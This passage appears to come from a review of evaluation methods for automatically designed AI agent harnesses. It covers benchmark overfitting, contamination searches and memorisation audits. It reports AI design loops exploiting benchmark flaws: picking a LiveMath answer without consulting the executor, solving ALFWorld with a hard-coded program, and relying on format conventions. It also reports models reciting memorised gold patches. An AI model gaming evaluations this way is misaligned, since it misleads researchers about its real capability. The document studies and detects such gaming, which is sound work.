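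Ding and colleagues first check that the gain is larger than noise would explain. An analysis agent then looks for shortcuts in the new harness and works out how to match the computation, and a person reviews both decisions. They applied the method to 25 combinations of design loop, benchmark and executor, using Meta-Harness, AHE and SkillOpt, which revises a document of advice, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the designer throughout. The gain on the search tasks was statistically significant in 21 cases. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%, leaving 32%.

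The averages hide large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Significant cases | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (producing many varied answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

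In 21 of LiveMath's 35 search questions, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proven. Whenever such an option appears, it is the right answer. All three design loops found this flaw. Meta-Harness wrote code that picks the option without consulting the executor, while SkillOpt and AHE added written advice to favour it.

Holding out questions didn't reveal the problem, because the same option appears in 53 of the 124 test questions and is correct in all of them too. With the smallest executor (0.8 billion parameters), the Meta-Harness design got all 53 of these right but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall test score of about 60% is therefore a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

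On ALFWorld, the new harness for the same small executor solved every search task without calling the executor, so a benchmark score for this system doesn't measure the executor. The harness had grown into a 503-line program with a table of where objects usually are and a fixed procedure for each kind of chore. It also solved 93.3% of the held-out games.

That program includes a recipe for cooling objects in the fridge, which can't have come from the search tasks because none of the 50 search games involved cooling anything. The designer may have memorized parts of ALFWorld in training, as Ding and colleagues suggest, or the recipe may come from general knowledge about fridges. Either way, holding out whole types of chore didn't isolate the test from what the designer had learned in training.

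A different problem with CREATE is that it rewards a large pool of good and varied answers, so a harness can score higher by making more model calls. One new harness made 20 calls per question. Giving the old harness the same computation recovered 49% of the gain for Claude Haiku 4.5, and for one Qwen model it made the old harness better than the new one.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether a validation set prevents overfitting. They let the Meta-Harness designer see overall validation scores but not individual results, then compared the harness that scored best on the search set with the one that scored best on the validation set. Choosing by validation score improved the held-out result in 10 of 16 cases and worsened it in 6. The average improvement was about 8 points on ALFWorld and SWE-bench and less than a point on LiveMath, where all the splits share the flaw. A validation set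 therefore helps, but it can't reveal a shortcut that also works on the validation tasks.

The average percentage gives a gain of 8 points the same weight as a gain of 100. The overfitting share also depends on what the reviewers count as a shortcut, which can be unclear. For example, a table of likely places to find a tomato is partly common sense. The reviewers can also disable only the shortcuts they notice, so the remainder may still contain overfitting. Two of the SWE-bench designs had a remainder of 100% but did worse than the starting harness on held-out tasks.

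### Shortcuts that hold across a whole benchmark

*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls a shortcut like the LiveMath option benchmark-wide. It relies on a habit of the people or programs that built the benchmark, so it works as well on held-out tasks as on the others. Task-specific shortcuts, such as opening a certain document whenever a certain question appears, stop working on held-out tasks.

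The main example is OfficeQA, a set of questions about old US Treasury bulletins. In 95.2% of cases, the line of text after a statement of units, such as "in thousands of dollars", starts a table. If a harness includes an instruction to look for units on the line above a table, the executor will do well on every question in the benchmark but may fail on documents with another layout. An instruction to keep track of the units of every number applies to any layout, because any correct solution requires it.

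To find such shortcuts, Zhu and colleagues keep the questions and answers fixed and change how the benchmark presents them. They might move documents between folders or change the format of search results. Because a new format can also make the tasks harder for the starting harness, they compare gains instead of raw scores:

gain lost = gain in the original format − gain in the altered format

Each gain is the new harness's score minus the starting harness's score in the same format. If a redesign adds 10 points in the original format and 3 in the altered one, 7 of those 10 points depended on the format.

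Their system, CHASE, builds this test into the design loop. After the designer revises the harness, a second agent called the Challenger looks for a format change that removes as much of the gain as possible. Automatic checks reject any change that alters a question, its answer, the supporting evidence or the scoring. If the loss also appears on fresh tasks, CHASE adds the altered format to a permanent list. It accepts a later harness only if the harness keeps most of its gain in every format on the list.

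On OfficeQA, the first revised harness scored 8.2 points higher than the starting harness on the search tasks. The Challenger then had the search tool return the same text in a different structure, and the revised harness scored 5.1 points lower than the starting one. CHASE discarded that harness and every candidate from the second round, and eventually accepted one with a gain of 4.1 points.

The clearest evidence comes from Syn-Ledger, a set of artificial bookkeeping tasks in which Zhu and colleagues planted the shortcuts themselves and could therefore remove them all. On 208 held-out tasks with the shortcuts in place, the starting harness scored 81.9% and HarnessEvolve, a rival design method that also checks its changes on held-out tasks, scored 93.6%. Without the shortcuts, the two scored 15.2% and 18.3%, so HarnessEvolve's gain fell from nearly 12 points to about 3. The CHASE harness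 scored lower than HarnessEvolve with the shortcuts in place, at 87.2%, but reached 38.3% without them.

Results on real benchmarks show the same pattern less clearly. On 21 held-out tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, changing the layout of the bug reports and tool output cut HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.6 to 3.8 points, while CHASE kept 10.5 of its 11.4 points. With so few tasks, each score is uncertain by more than 10 points in either direction. On 76 held-out OfficeQA questions, no method beat the starting harness by more than 1.5 points in the original format, which left little gain for a format change to reduce.

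A gain that disappears in a new format can still be legitimate, since a harness written for one company's database is meant to suit that database. The test shows how much a gain depends on the format, and whether this matters depends on where people will use the harness. The test can also reveal only the shortcuts that the Challenger targets.

### Moving a design to other benchmarks

A more demanding test is to search for a design on one benchmark and score it on another, which will usually have different conventions. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for coding agents in *TransHarness*. They had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro three times each, and gave the record of these attempts to four design methods that started from the same simple harness. They then tested the resulting harnesses on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that shares no code repositories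 with the first set.

The harness from Meta-Harness gained 2.0 points on the tasks used to develop it but lost 4.1 on DeepSWE, falling from 73.2% to 69.0%. Two other methods, Self-Harness and RRSI, each gained 0.3 points. TransHarness, the method Xia and colleagues propose, gained 3.2.

The difference lay mostly in how often the new harness spoiled attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. If *p* is the original success rate, *r* the share of failures that the new harness rescues and *q* the share of successes that it spoils, then:

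change in score = (1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × *q*

The Meta-Harness design turned about 47% of failures into successes and about 23% of successes into failures. With an initial success rate *p* of 0.732, the net change is 0.268 × 0.47 − 0.732 × 0.23, or about −0.04. TransHarness fixed a similar share of failures, about 49%, but broke only 13% of successes. A strong executor has few failures to fix and many successes that a redesign could break, so a redesign that helps a weak model can harm a strong one.

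TransHarness compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and turns the difference into advice with a trigger, such as rechecking the requirements once the agent's own tests pass. It discards advice that would be triggered in almost every attempt or that depends on the solution to the original task. When Xia and colleagues replaced the advice to recheck with a fixed correction, the DeepSWE score fell to 65.5%, well below the starting harness's score. Corrections that suited the practice tasks evidently lowered performance on other tasks.

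In a further test, scores rose with TransHarness in all 12 combinations of three executors, two kinds of harness and two benchmarks, by between 1.1 and 7.9 points. The individual gains are uncertain. For the two highest-scoring systems, the 95% confidence intervals run from −2.4 to 8.8 points and from −1.1 to 12.4. The consistency across combinations is better evidence than any single gain, although the combinations share test tasks and so aren't fully independent.

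Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, tried to make the design more general by mixing five benchmarks during the search, covering command-line work, office documents, banking conversations, bug fixing and a simulated personal assistant. The search started from a 49-line harness and ran for five rounds, each with 60 tasks not used in earlier rounds. The same model was both designer and executor, and it could reach only a few websites, such as software registries, while revising the harness.

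On held-out tasks from the same five benchmarks, GLM-5.3 gained 5.3 points and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5.0, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, which could be noise. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2 points. It had added a step that deletes old messages when a conversation grows long, including the user's request. As the agent's runs got longer, the designer misidentified the cause and made the step delete even more. Xu's loop accepted any harness that ran without errors. A validation set might have caught the decline, but the loop didn't have one.

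Xu then tested the GPT-5.6 Sol harness on five benchmarks that were not used in the search. The average score rose by 12.5 points, from 58.5% to 70.9%, but almost all of the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, which tests searching a large collection of documents. The score on that benchmark rose from 34% to 90%. The starting harness passed the full output of every command to the model, so the output of one broad search could exceed the model's input limit and end the run. The new harness truncated long outputs. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

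The improvement carried over, but it came mainly from adding a feature that ordinary harnesses already have. Codex, the harness that OpenAI's engineers wrote, averaged 71.2% on the same five benchmarks with the same model. Xia and colleagues cite a similar result from HarnessOpt-Bench, which tests models as designers. In that test, a simple harness still scored below OpenCode after it was redesigned.

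Xu's results also differ from those of Wang and colleagues on the benchmark they share. On held-out tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, Xu's redesign raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 66.7% to 84.7% and GLM-5.3 from 50.6% to 63.2%, whereas Wang and colleagues found no average gain. This may be because Xu's starting harness had no time limits on commands and no error recovery, so some problems were easy to fix. Xu also used different models and 300 search tasks instead of 45. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most.

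### How to build a sound split

Dividing a benchmark at random doesn't keep the test tasks unseen if some tasks are near-copies of one another. Suppose the benchmark of 100 maths questions contains ten sets of three questions that differ only in their names and numbers. If the experimenters randomly assign 40 questions to search and validation and 60 to the test, the chance that a given set ends up on both sides is about 73%. On average, about seven of the ten sets would be split, and a designer could write the method for a search question into the harness and get credit for it again on the test.

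The remedy is grouped splitting, in which experimenters sort related tasks into groups and then assign each whole group to the search, validation or test set. If question 12 resembles question 47 and question 47 resembles question 73, all three belong in one group, even if 12 and 73 look different.

Simple text comparison can find many of the near-copies. When Lee and colleagues removed test problems from their library of solved maths problems, they first looked for problems with identical openings. They then measured word overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. Two questions that share 18 words out of 22 have a similarity of 0.82, above their threshold of 0.8. The same check works for grouping tasks before a split, but it misses questions that someone has thoroughly reworded, so experimenters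 should also group tasks by source.

Whether tasks count as related depends on what a harness could learn from them. Coding tasks from one repository, for example, share file layouts and test commands. Ding and colleagues divided SWE-bench Verified so that every part had the same mix of repositories, which suits measuring progress on those repositories. Testing a harness on unfamiliar code requires keeping all of a repository's tasks on the same side of the split, as in the DeepSWE test. For ALFWorld, Ding and colleagues kept some types of chore and one type of room out of the search set, and for CREATE they held out whole categories of question.

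The sets also have to be large enough. When Xia and colleagues gave TransHarness 25 and 50 search tasks, the resulting harnesses lowered the DeepSWE score by 3.2 and 2.4 points, respectively. With 75 and 100 tasks, the harnesses raised it by 1.2 and 3.2 points. However, each task used for the search makes the final score less precise.

Lee and colleagues noted that Terminal-Bench is too small to supply both a good search set and a precise test. Xia and colleagues avoided this problem by searching on tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which let them use all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks for the final score. However, searching on other tasks gives the designer no practice on the kind of work being tested, so a method that needs such practice will look worse than it is.

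The experimenters should fix the groups, the task sets and the scoring rule before the search begins. During the search, the designer should see at most an overall score for the validation tasks. Even an overall score reveals a little about those tasks each time the designer uses it, so a long search needs fresh ones. Zhu and colleagues divided the 246 OfficeQA questions into 49 for the designer, 49 for the Challenger, three sets of 24 for confirming what the Challenger found in each round, and 76 that they kept sealed until they had chosen the final harness.

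Once the harness is final, experimenters should run it and the starting harness on the held-out tasks, using the same executor and the same amount of computation. Running both harnesses again with the tasks in a different format can expose shortcuts that work on both the design tasks and the held-out tasks. If the experimenters then revise the harness based on the results, they need a new test set for the next version.

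## Searching training data and designs for test material

A sealed test set protects a score only if its tasks haven't already reached the system by another route, such as a model's training data. Researchers usually look for such leaks by searching both their training data and the finished design for wording that also appears in the test tasks.

### How n-gram overlap works

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. Two people rarely write the same 13 words in a row by chance, so a long run that appears in both a test task and the training data suggests copying. The search has three steps:

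1. Normalise both texts, usually by converting them to lower case and removing punctuation, so that trivial differences don't hide a match.
2. Cut each text into overlapping runs of *n* words, moving along one word at a time. A sentence of 12 words contains six runs of seven words.
3. Count how many runs from the test tasks also occur in the training data.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMCP*, turn this count into a percentage. SafeMCP is a small model that guards an agent by removing dangerous tools from the list the agent can choose from. Its makers wanted to show that its training data didn't contain the test instructions. Their formula is:

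*R*ₙ = 100% × Σ |ngramsₙ(*x*) ∩ *S*ₙ| / Σ |ngramsₙ(*x*)|

Here *x* is a test instruction, ngramsₙ(*x*) is the collection of all its runs of *n* words, and *S*ₙ is the set of runs that occur in the training data. The vertical bars mean "the number of", and both sums cover every instruction in the test set.

Suppose the training data contains the sentence "Find the largest log file in the backup folder and delete it." The test set has two tasks:

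- Copied: "Find the largest log file in the Backup folder, and delete it!"
- Paraphrased: "Remove whichever log in the backup directory takes up the most space."

After normalisation, the copied task is identical to the training sentence, so all six of its seven-word runs match. None of the paraphrased task's six runs match, because the longest phrase it shares with the training sentence is "in the backup". The overlap is 100% × (6 + 0)/(6 + 6) = 50%, although both tasks ask for the same thing and a model could have learned either one from the training sentence.

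Changing one word can hide a copied task from the search. If the copy said "inside" instead of "in", all six runs would include the changed word and the count would drop to zero. Shorter runs catch more edited copies but also give more false alarms, because they match ordinary phrases. With *n* = 13, neither task is long enough to contain a single run, so the formula excludes both.

With seven-word runs, the overlap for SafeMCP was 1.45% on ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky tool use, and 0.02% on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. It was zero on a third benchmark that Wang and colleagues wrote themselves. With 13-word runs, it was zero on all three. The researchers conclude that there is no contamination.

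That conclusion is reasonable for copied instructions, but the search covered nothing else. Wang and colleagues built the training examples with tools from ToolEmu and AgentHarm, so the test included tools the model had already trained with. Their trial on Agent-SafetyBench, whose environments were not in the training data, addresses that concern better. There, GPT-4o's average safety score was 31.2% without a guard and 77.6% with SafeMCP.

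### What the searches find in agent training data

Papers that report an "overlap" may measure different things. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TMAX*, trained small open models on 13,565 generated command-line tasks and tested them on Terminal-Bench. They reported the share of training tasks that had any run of 13 tokens (words or parts of words) in common with a benchmark task description. They therefore divide by the number of training tasks, whereas the SafeMCP formula divides by the amount of test text.

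They flagged none of their own tasks. Of the six other datasets they searched, only TerminalTraj overlapped at all, by 0.5% with Terminal-Bench 2.0 and by 0.2% with Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier set of similar tasks.

A small fraction of a large training set can still matter when the benchmark is small. TerminalTraj has 5,648 tasks, so 0.5% is about 28 of them. If each one copied a different benchmark task, they would cover nearly a third of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. Or they might only have a stock phrase in common with the benchmark. The percentage is the same in both cases, so researchers should publish the matching passages along with it.

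In this case, the overlap doesn't seem to have raised the score. Ivison and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on each of 13 datasets. The version trained on TerminalTraj scored lowest on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at 15.9%, down from 20.5% before this training.

Both of these searches looked only at the benchmarks' task descriptions. Agents also learn from traces, and a trace can contain benchmark text even when the training task's instruction is original, for example if the agent opened a web page that quotes the benchmark. *WorkBorne* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to turn files collected from the web into 7,882 tasks, and recorded 15,485 traces of another model, Kimi K3, solving them. It searched the full traces, including the model's reasoning and the output of its tools, as well as the instructions and task metadata, for 13-word runs from three benchmarks,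 and found no matches.

If a benchmark instruction has fewer than 13 words, they check whether the whole instruction appears in the training text.

Zhou and colleagues then compared training and test instructions by Jaccard similarity, this time using five-word runs instead of single words. This can catch an edited copy that a search for longer runs misses, as the log-file example shows:

| Test task | Seven-word runs that match | Similarity of five-word runs |
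|---|---|---|
| Copied | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Copied, with "in" changed to "inside" | 0 of 6 | 0.23 |
| Paraphrased | 0 of 6 | 0.00 |

The highest similarity between any WorkBorne task and any benchmark task was 0.0122. Two instructions with 100 runs each would score about that if they shared two runs. An inspection of the 33 most similar pairs for shared goals, inputs and required outputs found no overlapping tasks.

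This is the most thorough of the searches, but two gaps remain. The 7,882 training tasks and 350 benchmark instructions form about 2.8 million pairs, and the inspection covered those with the most similar wording. A paraphrase that shared no five-word run with the original would rank at the bottom and not be inspected. The word search used only the benchmarks' instructions, so it would miss a trace that contained a reference solution but not the task's wording. To reduce that risk, Zhou and colleagues also searched tool outputs and source files for benchmark names and other signs of origin.

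An older paper, *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), used looser matching. The researchers had GPT-4 write some of their training tasks and worried that it might reproduce test tasks. They searched for matching runs of 10 tokens, allowing up to four to differ, and counted every token in a matching run as contaminated. They called a test task "dirty" if more than 80% of its tokens were contaminated and "clean" if fewer than 20% were.

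Only seven of 1,021 test tasks were dirty, and Zeng and colleagues concluded that there was no leakage. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, one of 200 tasks was dirty, but only three were clean. Many of the matches came from stock phrases. For example, a request for a bedspread partly matched one for a T-shirt because both asked for a price "lower than 60.00 dollars".

On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, six of 50 tasks were dirty. In one, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, and in a training task it had to heat a mug and put it there. Zeng and colleagues attribute the overlap on both benchmarks to how their makers generated the tasks. The overlap still matters, because an agent that has practised heating the mug already knows most of the other task. The paper's results on six benchmarks that supplied no training tasks are a better guide to general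 ability.

None of these methods can reliably catch a thorough paraphrase. The 2023 experiment that Angulo and colleagues cite showed that training on reworded test items can also raise a score sharply.

The risk of contamination is greater when a language model writes the training tasks, as Gemini 3 Pro did for TMAX and Opus 4.6 did for WorkBorne. A model that has memorized a benchmark task may reproduce it with different file names and a different story. Catching these copies means comparing what the tasks require, even when they share no wording. A second model could do the first round of comparisons, but it would make mistakes too.

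### Searching the design itself

A harness is much shorter than a training set, so researchers can search or even read all of it. In the Terminal-Bench experiment, Lee and colleagues ran a pattern search over the harness for task-specific strings. Such a search can look for task names, file names or known answers. The check mattered because the final score included the tasks used in the search for a harness.

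A pattern search works well when a harness copies names from a test task. If the harness contains the rule "when the task mentions the backup folder, delete server.log", a search for either name will find it. But the designer could also turn the same task into the rule "when asked to free up space, start with the oldest server log". The search would miss this rule because it contains no name from the task.

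Lee and colleagues also expect little copying for a more general reason. They argue that when a harness is a program, coding models tend to write coherent algorithms instead of brittle, hard-coded solutions. This may be true on average, but the LiveMath shortcut that Ding and colleagues found is a counterexample. The wording it relied on appeared in most of the search questions, so a check for strings unique to one task could easily have missed it.

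In *MetaVul*, Ceka, Garg and colleagues (2026) checked their designs in several ways. Their designer revises a harness for finding security flaws in C and C++ code. Each test item pairs a flawed function with its repaired version, and the executor gets credit only if it flags the first and clears the second. While revising the harness, the designer could read earlier predictions next to the correct labels for 202 pairs, so it could have copied answers. The final test used pairs from a different dataset, PrimeVul.

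Ceka and colleagues first looked for test pairs in the search data. Part of that data came from a collection that merges seven public datasets, and five of PrimeVul's 435 test pairs were in it. They removed the five, leaving 430.

In their results with GPT-4o as the executor, the revised harness got 103 pairs right before the removal of the five shared pairs and 100 after it, while the starting harness got 74 and 71. Each harness had solved three of the shared pairs, so the overlap added nothing to the gain. Reporting scores with and without the suspect items, as they did, is more informative than reporting an overlap percentage.

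They then ran two checks for shortcuts. The first confirmed that the designer couldn't open PrimeVul during the search, because its sandbox confined it to a folder of earlier harnesses and search results. In the second, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, read the text of all 44 harnesses and rated them from 0 to 4 on three requirements. One requirement was that a harness contain no banned content, such as worked examples, labels, hints about the dataset or instructions to favour one verdict. All 11 harnesses they kept for the final test got full marks on this requirement.

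The review can detect a harness that openly contains answers. But the reviewing model read only the harnesses, not the search data, so it could not tell whether a rule that reads like general security advice came from a single labelled example. It would probably also have approved the OfficeQA instruction to look for units on the line above a table, which seems sensible but depends on a convention of that benchmark. Researchers could measure how much such a review misses by planting known leaks in some harnesses and counting how many the model finds.

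Ceka and colleagues also wanted to rule out a simple bias towards one verdict. They report that the 11 harnesses flagged 31–49% fewer functions than the starting harness, so the gains didn't come from flagging everything. The gains could still have come from flagging fewer functions, because an executor that flags almost every function gets few pairs right and can score higher by flagging fewer at random.

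Pairs that an executor gets backwards, by clearing the flawed function and flagging the repaired one, help show whether the gain was random. Random changes would affect correct and backwards pairs about equally. With GPT-4o, correct pairs rose from 71 to 100, while backwards pairs, calculated from the published error rates, rose only from 56 to 59. The new harness evidently helped GPT-4o tell flawed code from repaired code. The gain is somewhat overstated, because Ceka and colleagues present the harness with the highest test accuracy among those they tried on GPT-4o.

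### Answers in prompts and error messages

Sometimes the benchmark's own text contains the answer, and comparing the benchmark with the training data won't reveal it. *Self-Reflective APIs* (Canedo, 2026) describes two such leaks in an experiment on error messages. The agent had to convert recipes by sending requests to a program, which rejected any request that broke certain rules. One group of runs received a plain-English explanation of the error, and another also received a structured list of the exact changes needed. In an early version, the two groups did about equally well, which suggested that the list was useless.

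The first leak was in the plain-English explanations. They were supposed to describe only the problem, but they also named the right brand, amount or replacement ingredient, so both groups had been getting the answer.

Removing these hints didn't widen the gap as much as expected, which led to the discovery of the second leak. The script that ran the experiment copied each task's success criteria, which were notes for the experimenters, into the agent's prompt. One of them stated that the agent should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream. Every group had received these answers, including the one that got only a generic error message.

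After both repairs, the structured list made a large difference for two of the three models:

| Model | Plain-English explanation | With structured list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.0% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.7% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0% | 63.3% |

Each figure comes from 30 attempts, and the difference for GPT-4o mini could be chance. The leaks had hidden a real effect, so contamination doesn't always make a new method look better. It can make the method look worthless if the baseline also receives the answers.

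The search for these leaks began because the result was disappointing and continued because the first repair didn't help enough. An equally serious leak that produced the hoped-for result might have gone unnoticed. Canedo now recommends running a script before every evaluation. The script takes the correct values from the answer-checking program, adds a hand-written list of likely rewordings, and searches every part of the task that the model can read.

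The script can find only what is on its lists. Canedo gives the example of an error message with a request for "a traditional French dairy substitute", which would bring the agent much closer to the answer without naming an ingredient. In a task about meringue, the plain-English diagnosis was already a complete instruction. Whether a message reveals enough to count as a leak is partly a matter of judgement.

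Command-line tasks can have the same fault in their files. Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review 14,601 generated training tasks, and it flagged 1,592 (10.9%) as having the answer or the tests in the agent's starting files. They repaired 1,018 of these and dropped the rest. A benchmark with the same fault would reward any agent that opened the right file. A designer might then learn to make the executor search for answer files and treat the resulting gain as a better design.

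### What a clean search leaves open

These searches cover only text that the researchers have. SafeMCP started from Qwen3-8B, and the main TMAX and WorkBorne models started from versions of Qwen3.5. The developer of the Qwen models published their weights but not their pretraining data. Zero overlap therefore means that the added training data didn't contain copied test wording, but the pretraining data may still have included the whole benchmark. For closed models such as GPT-4o or Claude Opus, outsiders have neither the pretraining data nor the weights, so finding no overlap in the data they do have doesn't show whether pretraining included test material.

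The same problem affects designers. A designer may recognise the benchmark and draw on memorised material to write advice that suits it, without copying any of that material word for word. An audit that searches the harness for copied strings would not detect this.

Ceka and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully exclude contamination from pretraining, but they offer three pieces of indirect evidence against it. The first is that the revised harnesses helped GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023, before the datasets they used were released. But PrimeVul consists of real bugs reported between 2008 and 2022, so the flawed code and its repairs could have been in GPT-4o's training data before anyone collected them into a benchmark. Angulo and colleagues call this derivative contamination. A much newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, also designed the harnesses, so GPT-4o's cutoff doesn't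 rule out contamination in the system as a whole.

Their second point is that the starting harness got only 10.5% of pairs right, and they say it would have scored higher if the executor had memorised the repairs. This makes it unlikely that the executor could freely recall the answers from the start, but a better harness could still help it recall them.

Finally, they grouped the PrimeVul pairs by year and found no consistent trend, although older bugs should be easier if the models had memorised them. This is weak evidence because even the newest bugs had been public for months before GPT-4o's cutoff, and for longer before those of the newer models. A comparison with bugs reported after a model's cutoff would be more informative. When the pretraining data is unavailable, researchers have to infer memorisation from the model's behaviour.

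## Testing models for memorised benchmarks

How closely researchers can test a model depends on their access to it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) calls access white-box if researchers have the weights, grey-box if they get only the probability of each token, and black-box if they get only the model's text. Most closed models allow only black-box access.

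### Completing a test item from memory

The simplest black-box test is to hide part of a benchmark item and ask the model to supply it. If the model reproduces text it couldn't have worked out from the rest, the item was probably in its training data.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models for memorisation using 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They hid one wrong option, revealed the right answer and asked for the missing text. Wrong options suit this test because they can't be worked out from knowledge of the subject alone. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option exactly in 14.2% of cases. When the researchers instead removed the longest content word from the question, the models restored it 47.4% of the time.

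The paper counts a question as contaminated if the model restores the missing word or at least half of the missing option, which gives a rate of 72.5%, far too high to take at face value. The paper's baseline for the missing word is a random draw from the vocabulary, which would be right about 0.002% of the time. But a model can guess "photosynthesis" in a question about how plants use light without having seen the question before. Options can be predictable too. After "I only", "II only" and "both", the fourth is probably "neither". Predictable text is the main cause of false positives in completion tests, and the remedy is to run the same test on newly written questions and count only how far the benchmark's rate exceeds theirs.

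DeepSeek-R1's results also look like a technical fault. The model never restored a word or an option exactly, yet it had the most partial matches, which Reddy M and Karmakar interpret as a diffuse kind of memory. But it also got only 29.2% of ordinary MMLU questions right in their tests, when guessing would get 25%, so the software may have misread its answers.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

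Completion tests are more informative on code, because a long passage is harder to guess than a single word. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source Python projects. The agent gets the unrepaired code and a description of the bug, and its change must pass tests it can't see. The original programmers' repair, known as the gold patch, is public.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes how the company came to suspect contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the parameter and correctly placed its introduction around Django 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's release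 notes without seeing the benchmark.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and could take up to 15 turns. It could change the tested model's instructions, reword its own questions or write the opening words of the tested model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the tested model had revealed. Because GPT-5 knew the answers and might give them away, another judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples, one for each model.

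Gemini 3 Flash provided the most convincing example of memorisation. Given only a task's ID, from which nobody could deduce the fix, it reproduced the repair to Django's username rules, including the file, the line numbers and the new pattern in both places.

GPT-5.2 also received part of a description, which said that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the right file and function and wrote the correct condition, which also covers a missing password, though the hint didn't mention one. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the check a few lines too early, before the code that looks for the username under another name. The check could therefore reject users whom a site identifies by email address. GPT-5.2 had evidently memorised the key line but not the whole fix.

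The Claude Opus 4.5 example is weaker evidence of benchmark memorisation than it appears. The model quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. But the repair simply deleted those lines, which were already in the public code and which an agent receives during the test. The quotation shows that Opus 4.5 had learned Astropy's old code, but not that it knew the repair.

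OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks produced strong evidence. It also ran its contamination checks on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, and found fewer and milder cases and no complete gold patch. This is a useful control because if the questioning creates false alarms, it should also create them on SWE-bench Pro. The control is imperfect because SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, whose patches may be harder to recite.

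OpenAI criticised the benchmark for faulty tasks as well as contamination. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A model will probably fail this task even with a working solution, unless it has seen the repair, which contains the name.

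Such faults make memorisation more valuable. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty, so a model that solved every task except these would score about 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark during training, so it stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

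### Reworded questions and newer ones

If a score depends on remembered wording, changing the wording should lower it. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite each of 100 MMLU questions twice, once as a plain paraphrase and once describing people and things indirectly instead of naming them. The six models tested averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

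The main cause of false alarms is that the reworded version may be harder. A question about "the president who signed the Civil Rights Act of 1964" takes one more step than a question about Lyndon Johnson. Rewording can also make a question easier. GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on the paraphrases, perhaps because it had written them or by chance. Researchers can measure the effect of rewording by testing it on questions that the model can't have seen and checking how much the score changes.

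Researchers can compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff without rewriting any tasks. The model can't have trained on the later tasks, so a sharp drop suggests that it had memorised some of the earlier ones. Researchers can also write new tasks to match an old benchmark, as the company Scale AI did with GSM1K, an imitation of the grade-school maths set GSM8K. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports that some leading models did about equally well on both sets, while some versions of Phi and Mistral did worse on the new one. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) puts the drop at up to 13%.

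Comparing a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff can give a false alarm if the newer tasks are harder or involve software released after the cutoff. An older model can help separate these effects from memorisation. Suppose a model scores 70% on old tasks and 55% on new ones, while an earlier model, whose cutoff precedes both sets, scores 50% and 45%. The new tasks then seem to be about 5 points harder, so memorisation could account for the other 10 points of the first model's 15-point drop. This estimate is rough because harder tasks may not lower both models' scores by the same amount.

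### Membership inference

Grey-box access allows a statistical test of whether a text was in the training data. Models tend to give higher probability to text they trained on, and membership inference tests for this difference. The signal from a single text is weak, because a model also finds simple text easy to predict when it hasn't seen it before. Dataset inference therefore pools many texts, compares a suspect set with a similar set that the model definitely hasn't seen, and tests whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

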